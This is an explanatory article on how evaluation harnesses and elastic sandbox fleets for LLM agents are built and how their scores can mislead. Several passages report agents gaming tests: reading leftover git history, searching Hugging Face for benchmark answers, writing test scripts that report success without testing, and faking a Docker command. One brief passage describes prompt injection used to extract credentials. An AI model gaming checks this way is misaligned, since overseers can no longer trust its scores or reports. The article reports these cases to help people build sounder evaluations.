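# Evaluation harnesses and elastic fleets for deployed LLM agents: how they are built and how they mislead

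## What evaluation harnesses and elastic fleets are

An LLM agent is a large language model that uses tools in a loop. It reads the situation, calls a tool, reads the result and carries on until it finishes the job or gives up. An ordinary language model stops after returning its output. The researcher Wolfe points out in *Agent Evaluation* that an agent controls its own workflow for a while and can change things in the world, such as a calendar entry or a plane booking. An evaluation harness is the software that runs an agent through test tasks, records what happens, grades the work and adds up the scores. An elastic fleet is the pool of isolated machines in which agents work, and it grows and shrinks with demand. They are used together because an agent needs somewhere to act, and a large test needs thousands of such places at the same time.

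Both can be large engineering projects. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the fleet that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses to train and evaluate its models. One unit of nearly 160 machines starts about 3 million isolated environments a day and has held about 380,000 at once. A single job may request 32,000. Academic groups use the same parts on a smaller scale. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) cut the time for 21,730 test runs from weeks to hours by spreading them over hundreds of virtual machines, at a total cost of about $40,000.

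Developers used to test language models without any of this, using fixed question sets such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, or HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The model gave one answer and a script checked it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) traces the move away from these sets. The best models came close to full marks, and the risk that questions had leaked into training data made the marks harder to interpret. The next generation of tests gave models tasks to carry out, such as fixing real bugs reported in open-source software (SWE-bench), running errands in a web browser (WebArena) or operating a desktop computer (OSWorld). These early agent benchmarks are now outdated too. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a version of the bug-report test, rose from 40% to over 80% in a single year, according to Anthropic's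 *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

### One refund, from start to finish

A customer refund shows how the parts fit together. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer-service test built around a small imaginary online shop. Its scores are long out of date, but its design is still used in *𝜏³-Bench*, which the company Sierra released in March 2026.

In one of the original tasks, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a $54.04 steel water bottle from a delivered order and exchange a pet bed and an office chair from the same order for the cheapest versions. The shop allows one return or one exchange per delivered order. If she can have only one, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to hear both figures. The return saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64, so the only correct outcome is for the shop to take back the bottle and refund her credit card.

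That is a *task*, a single test with defined inputs, a starting environment and criteria for success. Each attempt at it is a *trial*. Teams usually run several trials of the same task because a language model's output varies from run to run. A *suite* is a collection of tasks that a team runs and reports together. The imaginary shop has 115 tasks, and Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026), a packaged copy of the current version, has 375 across airline, retail, telecom and banking.

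The trial begins when the evaluation harness loads the task and asks the fleet for a *sandbox*, an isolated container or virtual machine in which one agent works. In DeepSeek's system, the request specifies the starting software image, processor and memory limits, network rules and a lifetime. The fleet picks a healthy machine with enough free capacity and starts the sandbox there. τ-bench is only data files and Python functions, so it could run without its own machine, but a coding task with a whole repository and its dependencies needs one. The sandbox gets a fresh copy of the shop's database, with 500 customers and 1,000 orders.

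A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction hidden from the agent, which also describes her as sad, in debt and very brief. The agent has the shop's policy and a list of tools, and can reach the database only through the tools. The policy requires it to confirm the customer's identity by email, or by name and zip code, even if she gives her user number. In a good trial, the agent finds her record, then the order, then the prices of other beds and chairs. It explains that she can either return the bottle or exchange the bed and chair, but not both, and gives the amount for each. It waits for an explicit yes before calling the return tool with the order number, the bottle's item number and the credit card. The call changes the order's status to "return requested".

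The evaluation harness saves all of this as the *transcript* (sometimes called a trace or trajectory), the full record of a trial with its messages, tool calls and results. The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the trial ends, regardless of what the agent said about it. For example, an agent can write that a refund is on its way without having called the return tool, so the order is still marked "delivered" in the database.

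This is why the *grader*, the code, model or person that scores a trial, has to check the database. In τ-bench the grader is a short program that multiplies two numbers:

r = r_action × r_output

The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the task's author specified, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages to the customer contain all the information she asked for, here the strings "54.04" and "41.64", and 0 otherwise. If either is 0, the whole score is 0, so an agent that returns the bottle correctly but never mentions the $41.64 fails. After recording the score, the harness has the fleet remove the sandbox and opens a new one for the next trial. If the harness crashes before the sandbox is removed, a fleet like DeepSeek's reclaims it when its lifetime expires.

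### Two kinds of harness

So far, "harness" has meant the evaluation harness, which runs the test. The word can also mean the *agent harness*, the software around a model that makes it an agent: prompts, tools, memory and control loop. In the refund trial, the agent harness gives the model the shop's policy, passes its tool calls to the database and returns the results. It is part of the product and is deployed with the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is an agent harness, while Harbor, which runs suites of tasks in containers, is an evaluation harness. Many authors call the agent harness a scaffold.

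Kapoor and colleagues' evaluation harness accepts any agent that provides one function, which takes a task and returns responses. Everything behind that function is part of the agent harness, and a team can replace it without changing the tests.

Anyone who reads scores needs the distinction, because a test of an agent never measures the model alone. Guo and colleagues describe an agent as a model plus a harness. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the company behind the Cursor code editor, gives two scores for the model Kimi K2.5 on a multilingual version of SWE-bench: 65.1% in Cursor's agent harness and 73.0% in the model developer's own report. The two runs may also have differed in other ways, but a reader who saw only one score would take it for the score of Kimi K2.5.

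The field has no settled terminology. In January 2026, the US standards institute NIST announced a draft guide under the heading *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and asked the public, among other things, which terms should be standardised.

### Why an agent is harder to grade than an answer

Grading a single answer requires the question, the answer and usually an answer key. An agent takes many steps, and early mistakes carry forward. In Sierra's tests of voice agents, the agent mishears one letter of a confirmation code, authentication fails, and everything after it fails too. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, with no chance to recover, completes twenty steps without error only about two times in three. Real agents do catch and repair some of their mistakes, which a single-answer test cannot measure.

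An agent also changes its environment as it works. Once the agent has returned the water bottle in one trial, the shop accepts no further returns on that order, so a second trial on the same database would fail no matter how good the agent was. What remains from earlier trials can also help an agent. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history, the log of past code changes, from earlier trials.

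Agents can also reach a goal by a route that the test's author never thought of. The best-known example is in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* and comes from τ²-bench, the second version of the customer-service suite. A distressed airline customer with a basic economy ticket wants to move his flight. The airline doesn't allow flight changes on those tickets, so the benchmark counts refusal as the correct response. Claude Opus 4.5 found that the policy let any passenger change cabin, so it proposed upgrading the ticket first and then moving the flight, which the rules permit in the higher class. The benchmark scored this as a failure. Anthropic considers the solution legitimate, and the wording of the policy allows it, though a real airline might prefer to close the loophole. The company concedes that in other settings the same cleverness could count as reward hacking, that is, gaming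 the rules of a test. Kapoor and colleagues found less debatable cases, in which some agents searched the website Hugging Face for the benchmark to find the answer instead of working it out. A grader that checks only the final answer would pass these agents.

Because of such difficulties, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government evaluators, excluded agent tests from the scope of its best-practice document. Many of the document's practices also apply to agents, but agent tests raise further questions about reliability, harness design and sandbox configuration.

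Teams combine three kinds of grader. Code graders run fixed checks, such as checking the contents of a database or running a program's tests. They are fast and repeatable, but can reject good work that comes in an unexpected form. A model judge is a language model that scores a trial against written criteria. It is useful for matters like tone, but its verdicts vary and someone has to check them against human judgement. Human graders provide the standard for checking the other two, but having them read everything would cost far too much.

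Anthropic sketches how the kinds of grader might work together to assess an agent handling a refund for a frustrated customer. Code checks that the support ticket is resolved and the refund processed. Code also checks the transcript to see that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded at most $100 and sent the customer a confirmation, all within ten turns. A model judge assesses whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly.

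The transcript checks address a weakness that Yao and colleagues acknowledge in their own grader. An agent that returns the water bottle without waiting for the customer's yes has broken the policy, but it still passes because the final database is correct. However, Anthropic itself warns against requiring a set sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid sequences that nobody anticipated. The sketch is compatible with this warning as long as the test's author requires only the steps that every valid approach must include, such as checking the customer's identity. A grader that also requires the agent to look up the order before the price list will fail good agents that do the job another way.

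### Test fleets and production fleets

Deployed agents and agents under test both need isolated machines that can run untrusted code and be discarded afterwards, so a company that has built one fleet of such machines has little reason to build a second. Cursor is the clearest case. Its internal platform, Anyrun, hosts the training of its coding models, its in-house test suite and the Cloud Agents that its customers use. In an account of training its Composer model, Cursor describes adapting the existing infrastructure of its Background Agents product and rewriting the scheduler to handle the scale and sudden bursts of training runs. Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, use virtual machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud only for testing.

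The load also looks similar in both uses. A sandbox is idle much of the time, waiting for the model to produce the next action, and Huang and colleagues report that this lets DeepSeek fit up to 3,200 containers on one machine.

Testing and production place different requirements on the fleet. In a test, the priority is that every trial of a task starts from the same clean state, with identical files, software versions and machine resources. Otherwise, a difference in score may only reflect a difference in sandboxes. State carried over from earlier work contaminates a test, but it is often essential in production, because a customer who comes back the next day expects the agent to pick up where it stopped. Delays also matter more in production, where a customer is waiting, than in a test, where nobody is waiting for any one trial.

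Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design that neglected these needs. The company's hosted agents first ran with the agent harness, the working files and the session record in a single container. Each session had to wait for its container to start before the model could produce any output, even if the work didn't use the container. When a container failed, the session was lost. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* adds that this common arrangement puts the code an agent runs next to the user's credentials.

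Anthropic's redesign separated the parts that had run together in one container. The session is now a log of events, stored outside the sandbox, that the system adds to but never edits. The agent harness runs separately and starts a sandbox only when the model requests one. If the sandbox fails, the model receives an error and can request another, and if the agent harness fails, a new copy reads the log and resumes from the last event. The median wait for the first token (the first fragment of a reply) fell by roughly 60%, and the wait for the slowest sessions (the 95th percentile) fell by more than 90%. Anthropic doesn't give the times in seconds, so it is unclear how long users waited before the redesign.

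If the machine fails just after the agent calls the return tool, an evaluation harness can discard the trial and start again with a fresh database. If Mei Davis were a real customer, a production system would have to find out whether her return went through before trying again, while she waited.

A test that skips all this is cleaner, but its agent runs under easier conditions than the one customers use, even on shared machines. Cursor narrows the gap by running, for each evaluation job, a copy of its production backend and client program pinned to one version. The score applies only to that version, so when the product changes, the team has to pin a new copy and rerun the suite.

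## Turning real work into repeatable tasks

A pinned copy of the product is of little use without good tasks to run on it, and the agent's own failures are the best source. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. A suite that small is enough early in development, when most changes to an agent have large effects, but teams often put off building one because they think they need hundreds of tasks. A mature agent needs a larger and harder suite because the remaining improvements are smaller.

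Suppose a shop's deployed agent refunds the wrong order. A customer bought the same lamp twice, for $60 in March and for $45 in an April sale. The March lamp arrived broken, and she asks for her money back. The agent finds the April order first, refunds $45 and closes the conversation, and the customer complains.

### From a complaint to a task

The first step is to decide whether the complaint deserves a task. Anthropic suggests reviewing the bug tracker and support queue and ranking failures by how much they hurt users. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) advises developers to pick one recent mistake and find the single visible action that went wrong. Here, the agent called the return tool without asking which lamp had broken.

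Some failures can be fixed without building an evaluation for them. Husain (2026), in *Case Study*, describes a team at Nova Escola, a Brazilian education nonprofit, whose lesson planner sometimes produced two learning goals instead of one. The team built an evaluation for this problem, though a simple fix would have been enough. It had also written its grading criteria before studying any failures, and then spent time labelling data for problems that mostly never occurred.

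Next, the team removes the customer's private data (name, address and card number) but has to keep the details that caused the failure: two orders, one item number and two prices. Giving each lamp its own item number during the clean-up would remove the ambiguity and make the task trivial.

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, had a related problem with an agent that investigates outages in customers' computer systems. Each of its test cases pairs the true cause of an incident with a snapshot of the signals available at the time. Barton explains in *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents* that the snapshot keeps the structure of the signals and their relationships, abstracted from the underlying data. The first snapshots held only the signals tied to the cause, and the agent did better on them than in real investigations. Adding unrelated services and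 false leads lowered the pass rate by about 11%, an unflattering result for a product Datadog sells. Datadog also lost 35% of its test cases in making this change, because the original data behind many of them had expired.

The third step is to rebuild the starting state. For the lamp, the team restores the database to its state before the agent's first action, with both orders delivered and neither refunded. If the shop accepts returns for only 30 days, the sandbox also needs the right date. For a coding task, the team usually restores the repository to the version just before the real fix.

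Then someone writes the instruction for the agent. InstaLILY's *Every merged PR is a benchmark* describes how the company turns merged pull requests (code changes that a team has accepted) into tasks for coding agents. The request is worded as a colleague or customer would word it, without file paths or hints about the original fix. Fullscript's *benchmarking the agents that write our code* describes a similar setup at a health company, where the agent gets a brief and only the grader sees the answer key.

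A realistic instruction can still be unfair. Anthropic's rule is that the task description should make clear everything the grader checks. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a suite of command-line tasks, showed how a task can break this rule by asking for a script without saying where to save it, when the tests check only one location. Fault is harder to assign in InstaLILY's results. The agent failed 22 tasks on every attempt, and in 11 of them its logic was right but it got a graded detail wrong, for example by inventing a field name when the codebase already had one. InstaLILY blames the agent, which is reasonable if searching the code would have turned up the name, but otherwise the task is at fault.

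The fifth step is to prove that the task can be solved, using a *reference solution*, a known working answer that passes every grader. For the lamp task, this is a return call with the March order number, the lamp's item number and the original card. The graders also have to fail bad work, and the obvious wrong answer to try on the lamp task is the original $45 refund. InstaLILY checks that the fix its engineers shipped scores 1 and that an agent that does nothing scores 0. It also rejects tests that fail before the fix only because a function doesn't exist yet, since an agent could pass them by adding an empty function with the right name. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also requires evidence that the tests reject incorrect programs.

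If a frontier model fails all of a large number of trials, say 100, Anthropic advises suspecting the task before the model. A reference solution rules out one fault by proving that the graders accept at least one answer, but the instruction might still omit information needed to reach that answer.

Finally, two experts judge the task. Anthropic's standard is that both would independently reach the same verdict and could pass the task themselves. Suppose the agent refunds $45, notices its mistake and adds $15. One support manager might accept this because the customer has her money, while another might fail it because the shop's records now list the wrong lamp as returned. The shop has to settle its policy on such cases before it can interpret the score.

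### A private codebase at Meta

*REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) automates most of these steps at Meta. It starts with real sessions in which a developer gave a coding assistant a single request and the resulting change went into the company's code. The developer's exact words become the instruction, and the accepted change becomes the reference solution. The graders are existing tests that fail without the change and pass with it.

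Rebuilding the starting state is the hard part. Meta keeps its code in one enormous repository, but its search services index only recent versions and its tools expire after 30 days to a year, so engineers can't rely on an old version to work. Instead, the pipeline takes today's code and reverses the original change. As later edits accumulate in the same files, fewer old changes reverse cleanly, so Meta has to keep collecting new tasks. The agent can also use the company's version-control tools, where it could look up the original change, so the pipeline drops any request that mentions that change by its number.

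Tests in such a large system often fail for reasons unrelated to the code. If the pipeline accepted a test that had failed this way as a grader, the test would later pass for an agent that had changed nothing, and scores would rise. To prevent this, the pipeline runs each test three times on the reversed code. The first two runs are warm-ups, and the test counts only if it fails on the third and the log shows no known infrastructure error.

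These filters reduced tens of thousands of candidate changes to 132 tasks. Five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of them. The top three were within about one percentage point of each other, too close to rank with three runs each.

People can't recheck every task each time the suite changes, so a language model decides which requests are testable and which tests are relevant. Two authors checked samples of its decisions. They agreed with each other on 85% of 100 requests, but on only 70% of 50 pairings of a change with a test. After they discussed their disagreements, the model matched their joint verdict on 87% of the requests and 86% of the pairings. Jha and colleagues conclude that the model is as reliable as humans at judging requests and more reliable at judging whether tests are relevant.

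That comparison favours the model, because when two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, their joint verdict still matches one person's answer. Assuming they kept the verdicts they already agreed on, the average annotator matched the joint verdict 92.5% of the time on requests and 85% on tests. By this measure, the model is somewhat worse than a person on requests and about as good on tests.

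*Benchmark Factory* (2026) checks its tasks without human labels. An agent builds a suite from a team's past code changes, runs models of known relative strength on it, and repairs the suite until their scores fall in the expected order. The paper acknowledges that such a suite could reflect the quirks of those particular models, so it also tests whether the order holds for configurations that weren't used to build the suite.

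### Environment set-up as a test

Installing an unfamiliar project and getting its tests to run is also real work. The company Imbue makes Keystone, which has coding agents do this job, and Imbue's *Keystone-Eval* (2026) tests Keystone on nearly 200 codebases. The agent must write a recipe for building the environment and one script that runs all the project's tests.

Some agents wrote scripts that reported success without testing anything. To catch this, Imbue deliberately breaks the project's source code in up to 20 ways and runs the script on each broken version. To earn a "mutation win", the script must pass on the original code, fail on as many broken versions as the best competing script does, and pass again once Imbue restores the code.

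| Model | Working set-up | Mutation win |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 75% |

The stricter measure reverses the ranking. On the numerical library NumPy, for example, Claude's script reused compiled files from an earlier build, so 48,968 tests passed even though the source code had changed. GPT-5.4's script rebuilt the library first and caught all 20 broken versions.

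Whether a model earns a mutation win depends on its best competitor, so adding a stronger model could turn old wins into losses. The measure also fails to detect some cheating. In one project whose tests needed the container program Docker, GPT-5.4 wrote a fake Docker command to make them pass, and its script still caught 11 of 20 broken versions. Claude openly skipped those tests, and its script caught none.

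### Resetting the environment

Leftovers like NumPy's compiled files can raise or lower scores on any kind of task. A disk that earlier trials have filled up makes good agents fail, and the failures arrive together, so ten failed trials may all come from one full disk. In Anthropic's internal tests, Claude read leftover git history that made later trials easier.

A reset therefore has to cover more than the files in the working folder. In a task taken from a real repository, the version history may contain the actual fix, and restoring the old files doesn't remove it. In the lamp task, the team has to restore the database and clear any notes the agent keeps between conversations. Replacing the sandbox after every trial, as in the refund example, is the safest method. A quick way to check a reset is to run the reference solution twice, with a reset in between. If the lamp is already marked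 as returned when the second run starts, the reset missed something.

### Balanced, capability and regression suites

On its own, the lamp task rewards an agent that always asks which order the customer means. That would annoy customers with only one order. The suite also needs a companion task in which the customer has ordered only one lamp and the agent should proceed with the refund without asking.

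Anthropic ran into this problem when it built web search for Claude.ai. Testing only questions that need a search, such as the weather, could have produced a model that searched for nearly everything. The team therefore added questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Finding the balance took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests. Mullen and Gunderman's sample test includes only a question that needs a search. It asks about the weather in Mountain View, California, and passes if the agent calls the search tool, so an agent that searches before every reply would also pass.

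Suites also differ in purpose. A *capability suite* holds tasks that the agent mostly fails, so that the team can see improvement. A *regression suite* holds tasks that the agent already handles and should pass nearly 100% of the time, so a drop suggests that something has broken. When the agent reliably passes a capability task, the team moves it to the regression suite and needs a harder one to replace it, since a capability suite at 100% can't register further progress. Datadog even writes tasks for abilities that its agent doesn't have yet.

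Datadog learned the value of regression tests after it added a feature that gave its agent the name of the affected service at the start of each investigation. The feature worked in a handful of internal tests, but it also pulled in irrelevant signals and made other investigations worse, and no test caught this. The company now runs its full test set every week. One of these runs showed that a new strategy for using tools made the agent worse overall, though it had looked good on a few cases. A single run can fail by chance, so Mullen and Gunderman prefer to track pass rates over batches of runs rather than block a code change after one failure.

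A realistic mix of tasks tends to become a regression suite. Fullscript weighted its 36 tasks to match six months of its engineers' work, and the first three Claude models it tested all solved every task in one of the largest categories. The differences between models came from a minority of tasks with a hidden trap. On changes to data formats, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 solved two of four tasks and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved none. These numbers are very small and come from single runs, though Fullscript doesn't sell any of the models and has no obvious reason to favour one.

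### Simulated users

The lamp task also needs a simulated customer, played by a model, like the one in the Mei Davis refund. τ-bench gives that model a goal, an identity, a history and preferences, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) adds that the model is prompted to reveal information gradually and not to make things up, and that it ends the conversation only when it has met its goal.

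For the lamp, the prompt would say that the March lamp broke and that the customer doesn't mention the month unless the agent asks. The task depends on the second instruction, because if the simulated customer opens with "the $60 one from March", the agent no longer has to find out which lamp broke.

Simulated users often make mistakes. In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), two people reviewed each conversation and found errors by the simulated user in 40% of retail conversations and 47% of airline ones. Most were harmless, but 12% of retail conversations and 13% of airline ones contained an error that made the task impossible. In a new telecom domain, the software environment limited what the simulated user could do, and the rates were lower, at 16% for all errors and 6% for serious ones.

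Even a simulated user that follows its instructions can be too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulated customers gave more details at once and complained less. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% for people, and 1% were short, compared with 29% for people.

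*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users can either overstate or understate how often an agent succeeds with real people. The study used 18 retail tasks, an older agent based on GPT-4o, and participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. With Americans, the agent succeeded 39% of the time on tasks where its success rate with simulated users was 60%, and 31% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users. Some of the second gap is probably luck, because the researchers chose tasks that the agent had failed in five simulated trials in a row. The agent's score also depended on which model simulated the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 in that role raised the score from 67.0% to 75.9%.

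An average also hides differences between groups of users. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of attempts by speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated users represented speakers of African American Vernacular English less accurately.

Both studies gave their human participants a goal to pursue, so neither could measure how often real customers lose interest. Chen could measure this in 2,790 conversations between a sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in each conversation, Chen gave a simulator the conversation so far and asked it to write the customer's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated replies. The simulator closely matched customers who eventually paid, but among those who never did, 25.1% of real replies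 showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. A team that tuned a sales agent on these simulated customers would overrate pushy tactics. The problem is probably smaller for refunds, where the customer already wants something, but real customers give up on refunds too.

Better prompts help only partly. Seshadri and colleagues narrowed the gap for some groups by telling the simulator to be less polite. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona based on their own findings, some behaviours became more human, but the overall match fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point scale. When Chen told the simulator that it could lose interest, it became less keen in the wrong cases, those where the person eventually bought.

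Training on real conversations looks more promising. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 87,677 support chats from a telecommunications company, with identifying details replaced. Human judges rated the best model's conversations almost as realistic as real ones, and far more realistic than those of GPT-4o mini, an old and weak model. A trained classifier could still tell them from real chats 97.7% of the time. The study didn't test whether an agent would score the same with these simulated customers as with real ones. Four simulators in Zhou and colleagues' comparison were also trained to imitate people but did not close the gap.

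Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard cases. If the agents rank differently with people, the team shouldn't rely on the simulated ranking.

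## Starting, isolating and removing agents on demand

Demand for sandboxes comes in bursts. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the fleet in which Amazon trains coding agents. The fleet created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks. One group of training runs requested 1.8 sandboxes a second on average, but 132 in one second when two runs started together. A fleet has to handle these bursts without paying for too many idle machines between them.

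### From request to removal

Amazon's fleet uses Kubernetes, an open-source system for running containers across many machines. A request for a sandbox first joins a queue, which releases at most 20 requests a second from each client process. The limit protects the shared services that approve each sandbox, choose a machine and assign a network address. A burst of requests can make these services fail even when the machines have room for more sandboxes.

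A scheduler then assigns each sandbox to a machine. One of Amazon's machine types has enough processors for 46 standard sandboxes but only enough memory for 21. Network addresses are a less obvious limit. When the default scheduler placed 1,000 sandboxes, it put up to 65 on one machine, and 254 failed to get an address at the first attempt. When Yan and colleagues limited each machine to three, none failed, and 99% were ready within 8 seconds instead of 57. They ran each arrangement only once, so other activity on the cluster may explain part of the difference.

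The machine then starts the sandbox from its software image. This took a median of 4.1 seconds when the image was already on the machine and 17.4 seconds when the machine had to download it. Trials can be lost if the time limit doesn't allow for downloads. In one check of 280 tasks, a 120-second limit left nine tasks without a verdict.

An agent also needs credentials, for example to fetch private code. Any program in the sandbox can read credentials stored there, and an attacker can plant instructions in a web page that get the agent to reveal them. In its redesigned service, Anthropic keeps most credentials in a vault outside the sandbox, and a proxy adds them when the agent calls a tool. Cloudflare, which rents out sandboxes, likewise adds them to outgoing network requests. *Tracekit Box* (2026) puts only a placeholder in the sandbox. Its proxy replaces the placeholder with the real credential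 in requests to approved destinations and deletes the credential from any response.

Sandboxes need protection from each other too. In a live check at Amazon, an unrelated container was able to run commands in other sandboxes. It could have changed the score by changing the files in a grading sandbox. Each sandbox now has its own access token.

An agent alternates between waiting for the model and running commands. In the traces that Yan and colleagues sampled, waiting took up 74–91% of a sandbox's lifetime. In a separate sample of 198 sandboxes, the agents used 10.5% of the processor time and 1.9% of the memory reserved for them. If the wait is long, such as when a user goes to lunch, the fleet can suspend the sandbox and give its resources to another.

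At the end, the harness collects the results. Amazon's training software extracts the agent's code changes and applies them in a fresh sandbox, where the tests run. Errors can occur at this stage too. An early version of the software could report a failed command as successful if the status message arrived in two pieces. Engineers later reproduced the fault in all 200 attempts, but the records don't show how often it happened in training.

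Removal needs a fallback in case a session hangs. AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents* recommends a two-minute limit on inactivity and a maximum lifetime, which can be at most eight hours.

### Containers, filtered kernels and small virtual machines

Sandboxes differ mainly in how they separate the agent from the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs use system calls to get files, memory and network access from the kernel. An ordinary container has its own files and view of the network, but it shares the kernel with every other container on the machine, so a kernel bug that one agent can exploit endangers all the containers.

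gVisor, an open-source project that began at Google, puts a filter in between. A program called Sentry imitates a kernel and answers most system calls itself, while a second program, Gofer, passes file requests to the real one. A small virtual machine, or microVM, goes further and gives each agent its own kernel on simulated hardware. Firecracker creates such machines, and Kata Containers runs ordinary containers inside them. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation below Kata's because the host's kernel still handles some of the calls.

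| | Ordinary container | gVisor | Small virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Shared with the host | Imitation kernel in front of the host's | Its own |
| Start | 1.5–2.5 s through Kubernetes | As for a container, plus the imitation kernel | Low hundreds of ms to boot; 0.08 s from a snapshot |
| Memory | What its programs use | Slightly more, for the imitation kernel | More again, for a full kernel and whatever the guest system holds on to |

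The virtual machine starts fastest, but the container times include scheduling and network set-up by Kubernetes as well as starting the container. Those times come from Yan and colleagues, as does the 0.08-second figure, which is for a smaller sandbox restored from a saved state. About a fifth of those sandboxes rejected their first command and needed a retry, though all were working within a third of a second. *Tracekit Box* gives the figure for an ordinary Firecracker boot.

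How much gVisor slows an agent depends on what the agent does. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare agents, reports that gVisor adds 2–5 milliseconds to each network connection and 20–40% overhead to sequential file reads. That overhead hardly matters for an agent that waits 0.5–3 seconds for each model response. But a coding agent spends much of its time compiling and testing, and *Sandlock* (2026) warns that build tools can run slowly or hit compatibility problems under gVisor.

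The main worry with microVMs is memory. Firecracker itself uses very little, but the programs running inside it use much more. Cortex's *Snapshots, copy-on-write, and the economics of agent sandboxes* describes virtual machines with 4 GiB of memory that used several GiB of host memory once an agent had started a compiler, a browser and other development tools.

Hosted agent platforms mostly accept this drawback because, according to *Tide* (2026), they put agents from many customers on one machine and need a stronger boundary than a shared kernel. Amazon's training fleet uses ordinary containers because microVMs would have required either whole physical servers or nested virtual machines, and gVisor only partly supports the network filter that Amazon uses. Yan and colleagues don't claim that their sandboxes would stop a malicious neighbour. Ordinary containers are a reasonable choice for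 a company running its own models on its own tasks, but a poor one for a service that runs code for strangers.

### Snapshots and copy-on-write disks

A snapshot lets a fleet shut down a waiting sandbox without losing the agent's work. Cortex, which builds a platform for coding agents, pauses the virtual machine, saves its processor state, memory and disk, and destroys it. When the user returns, the fleet rebuilds the machine from the snapshot, and the agent continues where it left off.

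A sandbox with 16 GiB of memory and a 128 GiB disk could produce a 144 GiB snapshot, which is too large to move at every pause. But most of the disk is identical in every sandbox, because it holds the same operating system and tools. Cortex therefore splits the disk into 16 MiB chunks, stores each distinct chunk once, and represents each sandbox's disk as a list of chunks. When an agent first writes to a shared chunk, the system makes a private copy for that sandbox and leaves the original unchanged, a technique called *copy-on-write*. If the agent changes 20 chunks, its snapshot adds at most 320 MiB of disk data. Memory works in a similar way, and on resuming, the machine fetches only the chunks it needs.

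Snapshots save memory because agents spend much of their time waiting. If 1,000 sessions are open and each is active a tenth of the time, snapshots reduce the number of sandboxes the fleet must hold in memory from 1,000 to about 100. The saving is largest when an agent waits minutes or hours for a person. A model call usually lasts only seconds, so moving the sandbox to remote storage and back would use more resources than it saved. For short waits, a fleet can instead pack more sandboxes onto each machine, as DeepSeek does.

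Snapshots also avoid repeating the set-up. Cloudflare reported in April 2026 that starting a sandbox, downloading the small JavaScript project axios and installing its dependencies took 30 seconds, while restoring the same state from a backup took two seconds. These figures are Cloudflare's own. The backup included files but not running programs.

An evaluation harness can use one snapshot to start many trials from the same state. Copying a sandbox mid-task is harder. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) points out that some popular coding-agent harnesses have to stop a Docker container, save its disk and start it again, which loses everything in memory. Its system copies the running container and shares unchanged memory between the copies. *DeltaBox* (2026) takes snapshots while the agent waits for the model, so the agent loses no time, and can restore a recent snapshot within a few milliseconds.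 *Planarian* (2026) combines saved processes with a copy-on-write file system.

All of these restore only the sandbox. If the agent has already sent an email or charged a card, going back to an earlier snapshot doesn't undo it.

### Warm pools and scaling to zero

A *cold start* is the delay between asking for a new sandbox and being able to use it. To avoid it, a fleet can keep a *warm pool* of sandboxes that are already running. Kubernetes' *What is Agent Sandbox?* describes a standard Kubernetes extension for this. A platform team writes a template and sets up a pool of sandboxes based on it. A developer's program then claims a sandbox from the pool without needing to know the details.

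In *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* (Royal and Hockin, 2026), Google states that its hosted version can allocate 300 sandboxes a second in each cluster, 90% of them within 200 milliseconds. These are Google's own figures, and they measure allocation from a warm pool, so requests will take longer if a burst empties the pool. Google also keeps suspended virtual machines in reserve, which cost less than running ones and can refill the pool quickly.

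Whether a warm pool is worth the extra processor time depends on who is waiting. Yan and colleagues compared three pairs of training runs, with and without a pool for the grading sandboxes. The pool cut the typical wait from 6.2 seconds to 0.12, but the runs reserved about 2.5 times as much processor time. After the first step, there was no clear gain in training speed. The average step was 8.7 seconds shorter with the pool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 38.4 seconds shorter to 21.0 seconds longer. Three pairs are too few to rule out a useful gain. Amazon leaves the pool off by default. Training can continue with other trials while one waits for a grader, but a customer who has just opened a chat would notice a six-second wait.

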